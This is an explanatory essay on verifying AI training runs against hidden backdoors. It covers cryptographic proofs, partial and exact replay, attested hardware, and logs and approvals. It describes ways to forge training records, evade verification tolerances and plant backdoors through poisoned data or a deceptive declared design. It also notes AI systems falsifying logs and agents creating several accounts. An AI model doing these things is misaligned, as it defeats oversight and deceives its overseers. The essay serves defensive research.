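Producing a proof takes much longer than verifying it. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single steps of fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion weights. Their method trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model fixed. For the slowest model, a step on one training example took 249 seconds to prove and less than four seconds to verify, and the commitments took another nine minutes. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) say that proving a step takes about a thousand times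 as long as running it. They also report that *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cut the proving time to between 17 and 31 seconds per step and can combine the proofs into one certificate for a whole run.

The proof in *zkLoRA* takes both the original model and the random starting values of the extra weights as given, so it would hold even if either contained a backdoor. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs that cover a whole training run, starting from the data and a random seed. Such a proof could use a seed from a coin flip directly.

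So far, proofs of complete training work only for small models. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) needed 70 seconds to prove each training iteration for a network with 12 million weights. At that speed, 100,000 iterations would take 81 days. The finished proof is only 165 kilobytes, though, and a verifier can check it in 20 milliseconds however long the training lasted.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes another problem. These systems prove a calculation in exact whole-number arithmetic, but AI chips round their results, so the proof describes a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

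One proposal is to record fingerprints of the real calculation as it happens and prove only randomly chosen parts. Independent devices would also record the traffic between machines, so that the trainer could not fabricate a run. The designers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the proofs. Nobody has built the system. The designers list 13 unsolved problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights at a time, both of which are common among leading models.

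In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the computation by proving something weaker. The trainer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves how well that checkpoint scores. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. This stops a trainer from submitting one model for the test and selling another, but it doesn't show how the model was made. A model with a signature backdoor would pass, as it would any other black-box test.

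### Replaying part of a run

An approach that needs less computation is to repeat only some of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer saves checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. A verifier picks some segments, repeats each from its saved checkpoint and compares the results with the trainer's.

If the verifier replays a random fraction q of the steps and the trainer cheated in k of them, then

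Pr[caught] ≈ 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 1%, the verifier catches cheating in 500 steps more than 99% of the time, but catches cheating in a single step only 1% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at catching a trainer who skips work or uses undeclared data throughout a run, but much worse at catching one direct edit to the weights. Tampering with the starting weights also happens only once, but the verifier can always check them because it knows where to look.

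Different machines round differently, so replays rarely match exactly and the verifier has to accept small differences. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described ways to forge records that passed the original checks. Some forgeries exploited this tolerance, and others relied on choosing convenient starting weights.

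Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* by making the trainer commit to a random seed in advance. They also relied on models temporarily remembering recent examples especially well. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data that supposedly came just before it, the record is probably false. These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the checks will almost certainly miss changes to just a few examples. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) write in *OPEN-1B* that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

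Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, set the tolerance more carefully. They compare gradients instead of weights, because later steps in the calculation can shrink a suspicious difference before it reaches the weights. They ran the same training on ten GPUs to measure how much gradients from honest training differ. With a fixed setup, the resulting tolerance wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results.

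Their system caught all the ordinary cheating they tried, such as skipping data. An attacker who knew the limit could stay below it, but in the tests the changes this allowed were too small to alter the model's behaviour as intended. The same attacker got past each of three older methods, including the original Proof-of-Learning and the method of Choi and colleagues, in at least one setting. The system adds 14.3% to the computation. It relies on a committee with an honest majority and does not cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state, the running averages that many training algorithms keep alongside the weights.

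*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and replays 1% of the steps. The fingerprints link each step to the next, so a trainer cannot swap the weights between two recorded steps undetected. In tests on models with up to 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer, and the system almost always caught data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found effective. But those tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. If a trainer recorded one improper step with matching fingerprints, only a replay of that step would expose it.

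### Repeating the whole run

A second party can reliably detect tampering by repeating every training step, provided that an honest repeat gives exactly the same weights. Rounding usually prevents an exact match. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, so their results can differ.

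Forcing the same order on one type of machine causes a fairly small overall slowdown. *DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly do this as standard practice, although it can slow one important operation by up to 37.9%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a total slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights. Separate chips of the same type can also produce identical results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found this when the chip model, software and settings were the same, though it tested running models, not training them.

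Getting the same answer from different types of hardware is much less efficient. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same result. Their software fixes the order of the additions in every sum. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and the seed also determines the order of the data. The team published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash of the model at every step.

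Training took 29.5 days on 48 H100 processors, about five times slower than with an ordinary optimised setup. The model scores lower than comparable ones on standard tests, partly because the slower training limited the team to a tenth as much training data.

The run had about 85,000 steps. Judging by the team's speed measurements, one H100 would need roughly 15 minutes to replay each step, or about 2.4 years for the whole run. A thousand volunteers with similar processors could finish in a day. But if they replay only one step in a hundred, they will probably miss a single improper step, just as they would with ordinary sampling.

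A customer without the computers to train a model can compare suppliers instead. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes sending randomly chosen segments of the training to several cloud companies and looking for results that differ from the rest. When half of the companies planted backdoors, the method identified 99.6% of them. It assumes that some companies are honest and that the dishonest ones neither work together nor plant the same backdoor. Su and colleagues got around this method, among others.

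### Training inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment could sign a statement of which training code it ran, with hashes of the data, the seed and the finished weights. The customer would check one signature instead of repeating any of the training. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast. But large training runs use thousands of chips, all of which would need attestation, and there seems to be no public estimate of the cost.

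The weakness is that this requires trusting the hardware. An untrusted supplier has physical access to its own machines and could use an attack such as TEE.fail to fake proof of training that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a handful of companies make such chips, which is a serious problem for an international agreement. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

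| Approach | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What the verifier must trust or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of fine-tuning steps (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times the step itself | The original model and the starting values |
| Proof of full training (Li and Fan) | 12 million weights | 70 seconds per iteration | The cryptographic assumptions |
| Replaying 1% of steps (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time | A checking program on the trainer's machine |
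| Exact replay on any hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion weights | About five times slower | One company's software library |

The largest models have hundreds of times as many weights as the two in the bottom rows. But the bank could repeat the whole training run itself for a small loan classifier.

### Backdoors that survive an honest run

All these methods compare a run with a declared procedure. If Snoogle also designs the procedure, it can declare one that produces a backdoor. For example, it might propose a network with an extra block for "fraud detection" that is really a signature check. Training would leave the block unchanged, and a perfect proof would confirm that Snoogle had followed its own design. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verification works best when a supplier provides only computing power. They leave open what to do when a customer also depends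 on the supplier's expertise.

The bank could insist on a published, standard method and ask for an explanation of any departure from it. This is harder in research, where people often change the method as they go. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying scientific training runs, therefore doesn't require researchers to fix the procedure in advance.

An honestly reported training run can still use poisoned data. The proof would then correctly show that the model learned from the declared examples, including the poisoned ones. Donaghy and colleagues likewise say that their audit does not remove biases from a model but does establish exactly what data could have caused them. After an incident, someone who has found a trigger can use that record to search the data for it and restore a checkpoint from before the model was first trained on it.

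Verification also forces the planter to use a weaker method. If the auditor has checked the starting weights, the data order and every update, the planter may only be able to mislabel examples, and Kaneko's theorem limits what mislabelling can achieve.

### Trusting the software that does the checking

Verification moves some of the trust from the trainer to a checking program. In the fast version of Liu and Sharma's system, that program runs on the trainer's own computer, and an obfuscated component signs the record. They assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter this component, although practical obfuscation has a poor track record. Their security proof relies on a stronger cryptographic method, which they replaced in the fast version to save time.

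Open-1B's auditors use different computers but the same proprietary library, so a flaw or hidden addition in that library could give them all the same wrong answer. A second library, written independently to the same specification, would play the same role as the second compiler in Wheeler's defence against Thompson's attack. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly suggests repeating calculations on several different trusted systems.

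The parties can also inspect the checking program together. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of inspection. It works best when the program is short. Even then, the parties would need to confirm that the program they run is the one they read, since a compromised compiler could add hidden code.

### Logs, signatures and second approvals

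Organisations can protect a model with simpler measures that need no new mathematics. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entry i)

If someone changes an old entry, every later hash changes too. An insider who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside. Liu and Sharma's training record works this way, and *SciCheck* commits each round of checkpoints to a ledger as a single hash.

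A log preserves a model's history, which helps an owner decide which checkpoint to restore. It doesn't guarantee that the entries were true when written. It also has to be out of reach of the people and AI systems whose actions it records, since they may try to falsify it.

A signed record of origin lists a model's hash, the data and code used to make it, and the earlier model it came from, if any. The developer signs the list, and a buyer can check that the file has not changed since. This would expose a tampered copy uploaded under a similar name, as long as the buyer checks the signature and knows whose it should be. It would not expose a backdoor that was there before the developer signed. The signing key also needs protection, because anyone who steals it can sign any file as the developer.

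Two-person approval prevents an insider from changing a model alone. Anthropic has a rule like this for access to weights, and a developer could extend such a rule to edits, training code and random seeds. But the second person has to understand the change and feel free to refuse it. Someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, and a junior employee may not want to question a director. The system must also check that the two approvals come from different people, because an intruder could create several accounts, as OpenAI's agents did.
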